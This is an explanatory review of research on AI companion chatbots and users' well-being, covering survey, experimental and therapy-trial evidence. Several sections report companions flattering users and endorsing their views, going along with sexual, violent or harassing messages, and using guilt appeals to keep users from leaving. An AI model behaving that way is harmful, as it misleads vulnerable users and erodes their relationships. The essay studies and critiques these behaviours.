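All three measures link companionship use to lower well-being, so that result does not depend on one debatable definition. The interactions with intensity and self-disclosure are less certain. In both the preprint and the final version, they are significant only when companionship use is measured by people's main reason for using the chatbot, and only about 133 people are in the companionship group on that measure. For the 51% who described their chatbot as some kind of friend or partner, the interaction with intensity is almost exactly zero.

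The donated chats cannot establish whether isolated users gain more or less, because the donors had used Character.AI for longer, disclosed more to it and had lower well-being than other participants. The researchers used a statistical model of who donates to correct for such differences, but the model in the published supplement includes only gender, age, relationship status and length of use, not disclosure or well-being.

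### What the interactions mean

The preprint's coefficients suggest that, among people who mainly wanted companionship, more intense users were about as well off as less intense ones. Each extra standard deviation of intensity went with 0.29 more well-being among people with other motives, but with a change of −0.01 (0.29 − 0.30) among those who mainly wanted companionship. The gap between the two groups is wider at high intensity because the people with other motives score higher there. This result is milder than the claim in one of the preprint's headings that well-being is lower the more intense the companionship use.

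If Owen mainly wants company and his friend uses Character.AI to write fantasy stories, the survey suggests that the friend would be happier as an enthusiast than as a casual user, but that enthusiasm would make no difference to Owen's happiness. That is a disappointing result for a companion, but it doesn't mean that intense use would make him miserable.

Among companionship users, more self-disclosure is associated with lower well-being. The slope is −0.31 (0.07 − 0.38) for this group and 0.07 (not significant) for other users. By contrast, people who confide in other people tend to feel better. Yutong Zhang and colleagues suggest that confiding in a chatbot leaves people vulnerable because it cannot offer real understanding in return.

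But what people disclosed suggests a simpler explanation, which is that people who already feel worse disclose more. Of the conversations with the most personal content, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. A survey taken at one time would therefore find lower well-being among people who disclosed more, even if every one of these conversations had made the user feel slightly better.

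### No clear difference for isolated users

If companions widen inequality, the well-being gap between companionship users and others should be larger among people with few confidants. In the final version, the interaction between companionship use and network size has a coefficient of 0.07, which is not significant. Taken at face value, it would mean a slightly larger gap for people with small networks. Using the preprint's figures, companionship users score 0.29 below other users when their network is one standard deviation smaller than average, and 0.15 below when it is one standard deviation larger. The interactions for the other two measures of companionship are practically zero.

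A non-significant result can mean that there is no interaction or that the study was too small to find one. To help distinguish these, the final version reports a Bayes factor of 6.55 in favour of no interaction, which means the data are 6.55 times as likely if network size makes no difference as they are under the alternative. If the two hypotheses were considered equally likely beforehand, the probability of no interaction is now about 87% (6.55 ÷ 7.55).

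This is only moderate evidence against an interaction. A Bayes factor depends on how large an interaction the alternative hypothesis assumes, and a small one is hard to distinguish from none with only 133 people in the companionship group. Still, this was the survey's most direct test of the social inequality framework, and the result doesn't support the framework. It doesn't support compensation either, since the well-being gap between companionship users and other users was no smaller among people with few confidants than among those with many.

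People with smaller networks were slightly more likely to seek companionship. Having one standard deviation fewer confidants was associated with an increase of about three percentage points in the share who gave companionship as their main reason. People with smaller networks were also more willing to disclose personal matters. These findings match only the first half of the framework, in which isolated people rely more on AI companions.

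### The preprint's abstract and the press

The results section of the 2025 preprint describes the interaction between companionship use and social support as negligible, with a coefficient of 0.07. Yet the abstract links companionship use to lower well-being particularly when people "lack strong human social support", and the introduction repeats the claim.

The claim continued to appear after it was corrected. *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), an article by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, links poor well-being to intense use by people with small social networks, and adds that the link was strongest when they mainly wanted companionship. Testing that addition would require a term that multiplies intensity, network size and motive together, which the preprint's models do not include.

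Stanford University (2026) went further in its own summary, reporting that users with limited networks felt lonelier after seeking emotional support from chatbots. The researchers surveyed people only once, so "after" wrongly suggests that they followed them over time. Loneliness was also only one of the six questions behind the well-being score. ICT&Health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026) is more careful in using "may", but it also singles out people with limited social networks.

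Another figure in the coverage is probably a misreading. The preprint and the institute's article both state that about 80% of donated chat sessions were about emotional and social support. But the preprint's percentages for all six conversation topics correspond to whole numbers of its 244 donors (196 for emotional support), so they most likely show how many donors had at least one conversation on each topic. That is a much less striking result than 80% of sessions.

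### Intense use and the size of the network

Network size did matter for something else, the link between well-being and intensity of use for any purpose. With both intensity and network size counted in standard deviations from the average, the final version implies:

slope of well-being on intensity = 0.25 − 0.11 × network size

For nearly everyone in the survey, more intense use went with higher well-being, and the link was strongest among people with few confidants. For someone with an average network, each extra standard deviation of intensity went with 0.25 more well-being. This slope fell by 0.11 for each standard deviation of network size, so it was 0.36 for someone one standard deviation below average and 0.14 for someone one above. It reached zero only at about 2.3 standard deviations above average, or roughly five to eight relatives and as many friends to confide in.

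Adding the preprint's coefficient for network size, 0.51, gives the expected well-being of four kinds of user, relative to the average participant:

| | Less intense use (−1) | More intense use (+1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (−1) | −0.87 | −0.15 | 0.72 |
| Large network (+1) | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Gap between networks | 1.24 | 0.80 | |

Isolated people who used chatbots intensely had below-average well-being, so the institute's article is right in a narrow sense. But their well-being was much higher than that of isolated people who used chatbots less intensely.

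Yutong Zhang and colleagues look at the same interaction in terms of how much users benefit from their social networks. A large network benefits intense users less (a slope of 0.40) than less intense ones (0.62). They conclude that intense use may undermine the benefits of having many friends. This is substitution of chatbot time for time with friends. If Hannah spends her evenings with a chatbot, she sees her friends less and benefits less from having them. Owen has fewer friends, so he has less of that benefit to lose.

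The data fit compensation equally well. Owen may get company from the chatbot that he cannot get elsewhere, while Hannah, who already has plenty, hardly notices the addition. In both accounts, the slope is steeper for Owen and the gap between him and Hannah is smaller among intense users, which is the reverse of the rich getting richer. The substitution account also implies that well-connected people are harmed more, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that companions leave isolated people furthest behind.

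Data on time spent with friends would help to separate the two accounts. Substitution predicts that well-connected people will see their friends less as they use chatbots more, while compensation does not. The survey counted confidants instead of hours, and found practically no relationship between the number of confidants and intensity of use (0.01). This is weak evidence against large-scale substitution, since people can neglect their friends for months and still count them as friends.

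Another possible explanation is the scaling problem that Rohrer and Arslan describe. People with many confidants already score high on well-being and have less room to score higher, which would flatten their slope regardless of the chatbot's effect.

The intensity scale may partly measure contentment, because people who are proud of an activity and have made it part of their day may be in better spirits than people who are half-hearted about it. Among the donors, whose companionship use the researchers measured from their chats, intensity had no significant link with well-being (−0.08).

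### Measuring offline support

The survey's estimate for network size, 0.51, is the largest in the model, but the questions on network size and well-being overlap, much as those on self-control and problematic use do. Participants reported how many people they could confide in, and their well-being score included how much support and belonging they felt.

Counting people's confidants is also different from asking whether they feel supported. Marta has a husband and several friends she could talk to about her medical test, so she is well connected by the survey's measure. But if she is convinced that none of them would understand, she may rely on a companion as heavily as someone with no friends. Researchers who count her friends would then classify her as low risk, while researchers who ask how supported she feels would classify her as high risk. Two sound studies could therefore reach different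 conclusions about isolated users.

A user's number of confidants, like their attachment and self-control scores, may have changed after months of companion use. Suppose Owen had four close friends when he installed his companion and has one now. A survey taken now would record him as an isolated person who uses a chatbot. Researchers would then treat his isolation as part of his background, even though the loss of his friends may be the main harm the companion did.

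### An experiment on giving up AI

An experiment by some of the same researchers provides better evidence that AI can displace contact with people. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. Compared with the one-day group, the fourteen-day group became less lonely (a coefficient of −0.10), met more people in person and spent more time socialising.

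Most participants (84.4%) used the AI most often for productivity rather than company. In their written answers, participants described asking other people for help they would normally have sought from the AI. Asking a colleague about a spreadsheet can lead to more time together, such as lunch, which asking ChatGPT cannot do.

The difference in loneliness remained, at −0.16, two weeks after people resumed using AI, perhaps because some of them kept up the contacts they had made. However, participants knew which group they were in, and people who give up a technology for two weeks may expect to feel more sociable. The effects are also small, and their p-values are 0.03 and 0.02.

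Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of displacement than anything in the Character.AI survey, though it concerns an assistant used mainly for tasks. The average effect doesn't show who loses most. Hannah could replace ChatGPT with her father, her friends or the person at the next desk, so she might gain more from a break than someone with nobody to ask. But she might instead gain less, because one extra conversation a day matters little to someone who already has ten. Giving up a companion could be riskier for an isolated user, who would lose the conversation itself and might find nothing to replace it.

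## How the companion's behaviour feeds or checks a user's habits

A company could change a companion's effect on someone by changing how it replies, which is less drastic than taking it away. The amplification argument depends heavily on those replies. Owen's habits may lead him to the app, but the app can strengthen them only if its replies build on what he brings to it.

Owen tells his companion that none of his friends asked how he was this week. The companion replies that this must hurt, and that he deserves people who check in on him. Owen then makes a broader claim, that his friends only ever call when they want something. The companion accepts that too and bases its next reply on it, whereas a friend would probably have pointed out that Owen hadn't called anyone either.

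An agreeable companion would agree with Hannah too. If she writes that she will ring her father on Thursday, it praises the plan, and she may become more likely to ring him. So a chatbot that agrees equally with everyone could still widen the gap between her and Owen.

*Technological folie à deux* traces this loop to both users and chatbots. People prefer information that supports what they already believe. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of replies, and raters like agreement, so chatbots learn to agree. The paper's simulation of paranoid users tests this tendency only weakly, because the researchers told the chatbot to play one of six characters, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. Studies of real users and their chats have mostly examined one link in the loop at a time.

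### Mirrored emotions

*Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) studied how companions respond to emotion, using more than 30,000 screenshots of companion chats that users had posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. A classifier scored each turn from 0 to 1 on eight emotions.

The tone of the chatbots' replies followed the tone of users' messages. Each extra point of joy in a user's message went with 0.33 more points of joy in the reply, compared with 0.17 for sadness and 0.11 for anger. Over whole conversations, the chatbots expressed less anger than the users and more joy and optimism. For seven of the eight emotions, users were more often the first to express the emotion strongly.

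Chu and colleagues also conclude that the chatbots escalated emotions, because replies to a strongly emotional message scored higher on that emotion than the chatbots' average reply. But such a reply can still be much calmer than the message it answers. Whether a loop grows depends on both of its links:

growth per round = a × b

Here a is how much the emotion in the reply changes for each point of emotion in the user's message, and b is how much the emotion in the user's next message changes for each point in the reply. The emotion grows only if a × b is greater than 1. For anger, a is 0.11, so each point of anger in a reply would have to add about nine points to the user's next message for anger to grow. That is implausible, even though classifier errors probably make a look smaller than it is.

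Companions went along with roughly 60–70% of strongly sexual or violent messages and about 45% of harassing ones. These rates may not reflect typical conversations, because people tend to post the chats they find funny or shocking, and the typical excerpt was only five turns long.

Mirroring Owen's emotions is therefore unlikely to be the main way a companion strengthens his habits. A calm, kind reply that accepts his view of his friends may do more to confirm that view than a reply that mirrors his anger.

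### Agreement

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery, by measuring how often chatbots approve of what a user has done or plans to do. Across 11 language models, approval was 49% more common than among humans who answered similar questions. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 Reddit posts about disputes in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

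The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned them to a model that endorsed their actions or one that disapproved. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the endorsing model were 1.03 points more convinced that they had been right and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were 0.61 points more inclined to use it again.

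This is good evidence for two links in the loop, since the reply changed what people believed and made them want to come back. It is less clear whether endorsement hardened people's views or disapproval softened them. The experiments had no neutral condition for comparison, because people often took neutral replies as approval. The ratings also measured intentions after a single conversation, although the letters participants wrote to the other person showed a similar pattern, with 75% apologising or admitting fault after disapproval, compared with 50% after endorsement.

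User traits barely changed these effects. None of the traits tested, which were demographics, personality and attitudes to AI, significantly moderated trust or the wish to return. In one experiment, endorsement convinced people more if they had positive attitudes to AI, and in another its effects were stronger among people who thought the adviser was objective. Attachment style was not tested, so its effect remains unknown. If Myra Cheng and colleagues are right that almost anyone can be swayed, Hannah is as susceptible as Owen, but she may still do better because the plans she asks the companion to approve are better for her.

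### Memory and constant availability

A friend might listen to Owen until midnight, but will then go to bed and may forget the details by the weekend. A companion with a memory can resume the conversation the next evening, treating it as an established fact that Owen's friends are indifferent.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested whether information about a user makes a model more agreeable. For two weeks, 38 American college students used a chatbot for whatever they would normally ask one. The researchers then had five models give personal advice with and without information about each student. A stored profile of the student, like those in chatbots' memory features, raised agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference in Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1. But Llama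 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable after artificial conversations that had nothing to do with the student, which suggests that a long chat can have this effect even if it contains no information about the user.

Constant availability would let the loop run more often. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, point out that relationships with companions have no natural endpoint. Human friendships lapse when people move away or fall out, and most conversations end because somebody is tired. Without such interruptions, Owen could go over the same grievance ten times in a night. Knox and colleagues present this harm as a hypothesis for others to test.

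### An experiment on warmth

An AI can also draw people in by behaving as though it wants a relationship. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a model did this. A relationship-seeking model joked, expressed simulated feelings, claimed to have had experiences and showed interest in the user, while a relationship-avoiding one was formal and cold.

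The researchers controlled this behaviour with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity while it wrote:

new activity = original activity + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ sets how warmly the steered model behaves, from coldest at −1 to warmest at +1, with its usual behaviour at 0. Steering is less simple than giving the model written instructions, but harder for users to override. In tests with simulated users, a request to act less like a friend almost erased the effect of written instructions but barely changed the steered model's behaviour.

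Kirk and colleagues recruited a sample of 2,028 British adults that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and randomly assigned each person to one of five doses from −1 to +1. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal topics or politics, and whether the model remembered earlier chats. The table compares users of relationship-seeking models with users of relationship-avoiding ones, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

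| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | 10.3 |
| How engaging the AI was | 7.4 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
| Reliance on the AI | 2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 |

Appeal and attachment rose with the dose of relationship-seeking up to about 0.5 but were lower at the maximum dose, perhaps because a machine that claims feelings and a past puts people off. The researchers also scored 100 language models from 2023 to 2025 for relationship-seeking. The median model released in 2025 corresponded to a dose of 0.28, not far from the peak.

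Enjoyment and attachment diverged over the month. Relationship-seeking models were 11 points more engaging than the others in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Participants also felt less understood over time. Yet their sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by 1.9 points a week, slightly faster with warmer models (p = 0.045). About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as a possible sign of dependence. They estimate that relationship-seeking models produced one extra case of this pattern for every 20 users.

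Much of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. The increase also occurred with the cold models, so part of it may have been regret that the study was ending. The question covered only sadness, which is much milder than the grief some Replika users expressed after updates.

After a month, the model's warmth had made no detectable difference to psychosocial health. The difference was −0.02 standard deviations for emotional health (95% interval −0.10 to 0.06) and 0.05 for social health (−0.04 to 0.13), which is consistent only with small effects. But everyone in the trial talked to an AI, so it tested the benefit of a warm model over a cold one, not the benefit of having a companion at all.

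After a month of personal conversations with the AI, people's emotional health was no better than that of a separate group who had used it only once, but after a month of political conversations it was 0.16 standard deviations better than that group's. The comparison is rough because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

Memory had little effect on most outcomes, even though participants usually noticed it. This finding and the results from Jain and colleagues together suggest that memory can make some models more agreeable without making people more attached to them.

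User traits predicted how people responded to the AI in general. Heavy AI users scored 11.4 points higher on sadness at the end of the week than people who had rarely or never used AI. People with poorer social health found the AI less engaging but were more interested in AI companionship afterwards.

Kirk and colleagues then tested whether traits changed the effect of combining a relationship-seeking model with personal topics, the condition most like real companion use. None of the 104 interactions remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In the moderation model's terms, many traits were associated with outcomes (b₂), but none clearly changed the effect of this combination (b₃).

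This counts against the idea that warmth harms only a vulnerable minority. But only about a fifth of participants were in the combined condition, and a correction for 104 tests is strict, so the study could have missed moderate differences. The researchers also do not report on attachment style or self-control.

### Designs that could break the loop

Of the changes researchers propose, disagreement has the most direct evidence, because Myra Cheng and colleagues compared an agreeing model with a disapproving one. Milder changes did not make endorsement less persuasive. A neutral tone made no difference, and people who knew the reply came from an AI trusted it less but were swayed just as much. California now requires companions to remind users periodically that they are not talking to a human. These reminders may have other benefits, but this result suggests they will not stop Owen from believing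 a companion that takes his side.

People trusted the disapproving model less and were less keen to return, so the only company to introduce disagreement might lose users to its rivals. Owen, who fears rejection, might also take a critical reply as another rejection and switch to a more flattering app. Participants in the warmth experiment found the relationship-avoiding models slightly more engaging as the weeks passed, which gives some reason for optimism, but unlike Owen, they were paid to come back.

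As evidence for session limits, Knox and colleagues cite a social media experiment in which a limit of 30 minutes a day reduced loneliness and depression over three weeks. In the warmth experiment, people grew attached even though sessions lasted ten minutes at most. Short sessions alone may therefore not prevent attachment, but the experiment had no group with unlimited access, so nobody can tell how much they helped. Chu and colleagues propose pauses and reminders that the companion is artificial, but did not test them.

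The companion could encourage Owen to seek from other people what it cannot provide. When he complains that nobody asked how he was, it could suggest messaging a friend, who might explain the silence. Knox and colleagues recommend that companions encourage time with friends and family and respond positively when users mention other relationships. They do not test this either. Researchers could do so by giving half of a group of new users a companion with such prompts, then comparing how often each half saw their friends. The prompts might backfire if Owen felt the companion was trying to get rid of him.

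Companies could also stop companions from putting emotional pressure on users who want to leave. Knox and colleagues describe an analysis by De Freitas and others of how popular companions respond when a user says goodbye. Common replies included appeals to guilt, hints that the user would miss something, and language implying that the user needed permission to go. The analysis shows that companions do this, but not how much users would benefit if companies stopped it.

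A companion can let a user leave without being cold. At the end of the warmth experiment, participants could choose to say goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest model, 16% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2–3.5% for the other models.

### Who is responsible

Some critics fear that research on user traits will give companies an excuse. If Owen's attachment anxiety explains his dependence, the company can argue that the problem lies with him. That argument is hard to make under Knox and colleagues' definition of harm, which says a companion harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. By this standard, a company whose app makes Owen worse off cannot defend itself by pointing out that Hannah is fine.

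The experiments give this side some support. Changing the model's replies changed the average user's beliefs and attachment, and the traits researchers tested made little difference to those effects. *Technological folie à deux*, three of whose authors work for Microsoft or Google DeepMind, accepts that the balance between encouraging companionship and keeping boundaries is partly a design choice. It adds that people may treat any fluent, adaptable chatbot as a companion, whatever its makers intend.

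Uniform limits, however, might take something valuable from people who use companions well. Knox and colleagues mention research in which conversational agents showed promise for helping autistic adolescents manage daily routines and practise talking to people. A 30-minute limit could cut Hannah off mid-rehearsal, or someone with nobody else to talk to at three in the morning. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s has the same drawback, since it applies to teenagers who benefit as well as to those who cannot stop.

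The two sides are easier to reconcile if we compare the harm each measure could do to users. Probably no one benefits from feeling guilty about closing an app, so companies could remove that pressure for everyone without knowing who is anxious. Time limits are harder to justify for everyone because they could harm some people, and there is little evidence about which people.

### The privacy cost of targeted protection

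A company could apply stricter limits only to users at risk, but it would first have to identify them. *Technological folie à deux* suggests software that detects signs of vulnerability in chats and adjusts the safeguards, preferably while preserving privacy. Chats contain a lot of information about users. In the study by Jain and colleagues, 71% of the students judged that GPT 4.1 Mini understood their political views somewhat accurately after two weeks. The researchers also cite work in which language models inferred personality traits from conversations of just 15 turns.

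Even a fairly accurate detector of at-risk users would make many mistakes. If 50 of 1,000 users are at risk, and the software flags 80% of them but also 10% of the others, it would flag 40 people who need protection and 95 who do not. About 70% of its warnings would be wrong. If it wrongly flagged Hannah, she might lose access to an app that helps her, and the company would have a record describing her as emotionally vulnerable.

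Companies could also profit from such a record, since the users who most need protection may be the easiest to keep as customers. Companies already use intimate conversations for other purposes. Letters to Strangers' *the risks of relying on AI for emotional support* describes how Talkspace, an online therapy company, is training an AI therapy product on 140 million message exchanges. Talkspace removes users' names, but a detailed account of someone's life can still identify them.

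Users could avoid this kind of profiling by setting their own limits, but the research on social media suggests that a limit would help Owen only once he recognised that he needed one.

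## Therapeutic chatbot trials and who improved

In the experiments on flattery and warmth, users' traits had little effect on their responses, but the researchers did not report on attachment style. The best test so far of whether attachment style matters is a trial of a therapeutic chatbot called Kai. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, measured attachment, loneliness and perceived support in 977 distressed university students in Israel, then randomly assigned some of them to use Kai. The most vulnerable students gained the most from it.

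### The Kai trial

The students were 18 to 32 years old and had reported anxiety or low mood on a short screening questionnaire. The researchers excluded anyone who was psychotic, acutely suicidal or already in treatment. They gave 329 students access to Kai for 12 weeks, put 324 in group therapy and left 324 on a waitlist.

Kai runs in WhatsApp or iMessage and offers exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy and related treatments. It also provides a short session each morning, a guided reflection each evening, and open-ended conversation at any hour. The researchers encouraged students to use it at least three times a week. The therapy groups had about 20 members and met weekly for 90 minutes with a clinical psychologist, who taught many of the same techniques.

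The table shows each group's average scores at the start and after 12 weeks.

| Outcome | Kai | Group therapy | Waitlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (0–21) | 7.22 → 6.31 | 7.47 → 8.65 | 7.50 → 8.66 |
| Depression (0–27) | 7.64 → 6.72 | 8.15 → 7.88 | 7.91 → 8.90 |
| Well-being (0–100) | 54.86 → 61.40 | 52.39 → 53.10 | 52.95 → 50.39 |

Kai users' anxiety fell by only 0.91 points, but this was 2.08 points better than the change among students on the waitlist. More than half of that difference came from a rise in anxiety among the waitlisted students, and anxiety rose just as much in group therapy. Shoshani told Dolan (2026), in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*, that the trial took place during a prolonged period of national stress, which is a likely reason for the rise.

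The comparison is still fair, because the researchers assigned students at random and all three groups lived through the same months. But Kai mainly kept anxiety from rising, so its effect might be smaller in calmer times. Its advantage over group therapy is also less impressive than it sounds, since group therapy did no better than the waitlist on anxiety.

Kai users scored 1.91 points better on depression than the waitlist group but had no clear advantage over the group therapy participants. Post-traumatic stress symptoms did not differ between the three groups. Three months after the programme ended, Kai users were still 2.01 points less anxious than the waitlist group.

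These differences are modest. Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, doubted that the students actually felt less depressed or anxious (The Washington Times, 2026). *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* describes falls of 3.57 to 3.96 points on the same anxiety scale as close to the smallest change that matters clinically. Kai's average advantage was little more than half of that.

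But some students may have improved much more than the average. Among those who started with an anxiety score of 10 or higher, the usual clinical cutoff, 56.5% of Kai users scored below 10 after 12 weeks, compared with 10.4% in group therapy and 7.3% on the waitlist. A drop from 10 to 9 is enough to count, so scoring below the cutoff doesn't always mean recovery, but the gap between the groups is large.

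### Who gained most

Shoshani and colleagues then tested whether four traits, all measured before the programme, changed Kai's effect. The next table shows the effect on anxiety for participants low and high in each trait.

| Trait | Effect on more vulnerable students | Effect on less vulnerable students | Difference | p-value of interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −2.92 | −1.14 | 1.78 | < 0.001 |
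| Attachment anxiety | −2.60 | −1.55 | 1.05 | 0.004 |
| Perceived support | −2.65 | −2.11 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| Attachment avoidance | −2.41 | −1.99 | 0.42 | 0.04 |

These figures must be differences from similar students on the waitlist, not falls from the students' own starting scores. The average Kai user's anxiety fell by only 0.91 points, less than either loneliness figure, and the two loneliness figures average 2.03, which is close to Kai's overall advantage over the waitlist. Very lonely students ended up 2.92 points less anxious than they would have been without Kai, and students who were not lonely ended up 1.14 points less anxious.

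This is compensation. Suppose that without Kai a lonely student would have ended at 11 and a less lonely one at 7. With Kai they end at about 8.1 and 5.9, so the gap between them shrinks from 4 points to 2.2. In the moderation model's terms, b₂ is positive and b₃ is negative, whereas amplification would give them the same sign. (Shoshani and colleagues write that vulnerability "amplified the positive effects", which means the same as compensation here.)

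A student with Owen's attachment anxiety would improve by about one point more than a student like Hannah. Both would improve, since Kai lowered anxiety for people at the low and high ends of every trait.

The researchers predicted the trial's subgroup result, which is one of the main conditions for trusting such a result. ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), the trial's entry in a public registry, lists the hypothesis that students with more loneliness, less support and more insecure attachment would benefit more, particularly in anxiety. The entry dates from 12 May 2025, a month after data collection began. No student could have finished the 12 weeks before July, so the researchers made the prediction before they could see the outcome.

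The study tested whether each of four traits moderated each of five outcomes. Six of these 20 interactions were significant, when chance alone would produce about one. Only the results for loneliness, on anxiety and on depression, would clearly survive a strict correction for 20 tests, though the result for attachment anxiety comes close. The result for avoidance is weak, and the published 95% interval for the less avoidant students (−2.26 to −1.26) is not centred on the estimate of −1.99, so at least one of those numbers is probably wrong. Attachment style moderated only the anxiety outcome.

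Rohrer and Arslan's scaling problem may account for some of these interactions, since cutting everyone's anxiety by the same percentage would take the most points off the most anxious students. This would explain the whole loneliness result only if lonely students started out 2.6 times as anxious as the others (2.92 ÷ 1.14), which is a large difference. For avoidance, the students who improved more would need to have been only 1.2 times as anxious, which is plausible. The trial researchers do not report how anxious each subgroup was at the start or whether severity itself moderated the effect.

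Lonelier students also benefited more from group therapy, in anxiety and, less clearly, in depression. Its average effect on anxiety was almost zero, which implies that it helped lonely students and, if anything, left the others slightly worse off than students on the waitlist. Loneliness may therefore predict who benefits from any kind of help, but the pattern could also be due to chance. The researchers compared both treatments with the same waitlist, so if the lonely students on it happened to have a particularly bad spring, both Kai and group therapy would look more effective for lonely students.

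Kai raised well-being by 9.42 points among lonely students and 4.88 among the rest, but lonely students gained less than others from group therapy. Perhaps lonely people find it hard to feel better in a room with 20 strangers. Attachment style did not significantly moderate the effects of group therapy. Insecure students might find something in a chatbot that a group lacks, but a significant result for Kai and a non-significant one for group therapy do not prove that the two treatments differ.

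### Messages and improvement

Shoshani and colleagues suggest that lonely students gained more because they used Kai more. The 51 loneliest Kai users wrote an average of 2,490 words a week and spent about two hours a week with it, while the 71 least lonely wrote 1,217 words and spent about one hour.

To test the idea, the researchers combined loneliness, low support, attachment anxiety and avoidance into one measure of vulnerability, and treated the number of messages as a mediator. Their standardised coefficients were:

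total link = direct link + (vulnerability to messages × messages to change in anxiety)

−0.20 = −0.02 + (0.41 × −0.44)

The result is close to the reported total link of −0.22. Vulnerable students sent more messages, and students who sent more messages improved more. Once the researchers accounted for the number of messages, vulnerability had almost no link with improvement. In a related analysis, each additional 100 messages was associated with about one point less anxiety at the end of the programme.

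If this account is right, Kai compensates for vulnerability through heavy use, which is more often associated with problems among companion users. However, the analysis cannot show that sending more messages makes people better, because the researchers randomly assigned who received Kai but the students chose how much to write. A student who feels calmer after the first week has a reason to continue, while one who feels no different will probably lose interest. By week 12, 39% of Kai users were no longer active. If many of them left because it wasn't working, the higher message counts among students who improved were partly a result of their improvement rather than its cause.

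Students who wrote a lot may also have been more determined to get better, and so more likely to practise the breathing exercises or talk to a friend. Their determination would then have caused both the writing and the improvement.

The researchers ran this analysis after the trial and describe it as exploratory. They had registered the prediction that students who sent more messages would improve more, but not the whole chain of effects from vulnerability to messages to improvement. Because they fit that chain to data they had already seen, the analysis is not an independent test of it.

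Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues also offered a different explanation in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, an April 2026 paper on what appears to be the same trial. It emphasised therapeutic alliance, a patient's sense of trust in and connection with a therapist. Students who rated Kai more highly as a helper sent more messages (0.31) and improved more (−0.58). But according to the registry, students gave these ratings at the end of the 12 weeks, so some may have rated Kai highly because they already felt better.

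The number of messages can also understate the benefit of using a chatbot if people stop because they feel better. In a trial of a chatbot called Ash, reported in *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that 22.3% of the people who stopped using it within six weeks had already improved. To find out whether use itself helps, researchers would have to vary it at random, for example by sending daily reminders to only half of the users.

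### Doubts about the Kai trial

Dolan reports that Anat Shoshani, who led the trial, is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company behind the chatbot. A research assistant with no ties to the company randomly assigned the students to groups, and the data analysts did not know which group was which. According to the registry, the researchers paid for the study themselves. But the students knew whether they had Kai, and they rated every outcome themselves. Students who had hoped for help but were put on a waitlist may have felt worse for that reason alone.

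Missing data are a bigger problem at the follow-up than at 12 weeks. The July report gives 12-week scores for all 977 students, which is unusual for a trial of this length, although academic credit may have encouraged them to keep responding. Three months later, only 629 (64%) responded. The researchers analysed only those students and described no attempt to fill in the missing scores.

Each group lost about the same share of participants overall, but among students who started above the clinical cutoff for anxiety, 58% of Kai users responded at follow-up, compared with 71% in group therapy and 63% on the waitlist. If the missing Kai users were mostly people Kai had not helped, the lasting benefit is smaller than it appears. With fewer than 100 students above the cutoff in the Kai group, the difference could also be due to chance.

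The researchers randomised 995 students according to the April report but 977 according to the July report, which gives no reason for the difference. The missing students make little difference to the average benefit for anxiety, which was 2.15 points over the waitlist in one report and 2.08 in the other. The researchers had also registered substance use as a main outcome, but the July report has no results for it.

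The Kai trial also tested a chatbot backed by human staff. Software screened students' messages for signs of acute distress, and licensed clinicians reviewed the flagged conversations and could contact the student directly. The trial therefore cannot show how many students would have come to harm without this oversight.

The researchers left out the outcomes that matter most to the argument about companions. They did not measure emotional dependence, problematic use or time spent with other people. They used loneliness to predict who would benefit but did not report whether students became less lonely. About 76% of Kai users wanted to keep using it after the trial, which might reflect a good product or growing reliance.

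The trial does not contradict Heng and Zhang's finding that anxiously attached people report more problematic chatbot use, since students could have become both calmer and more dependent on the chatbot.

One result does suggest substitution. Dolan reports that Kai users became less likely to say they would seek traditional therapy, as the researchers had predicted. Some may have felt well enough not to need it, while others may have settled for Kai when a therapist would have helped them more, but the result does not distinguish between these explanations.

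### Agreement and conflict with other trials

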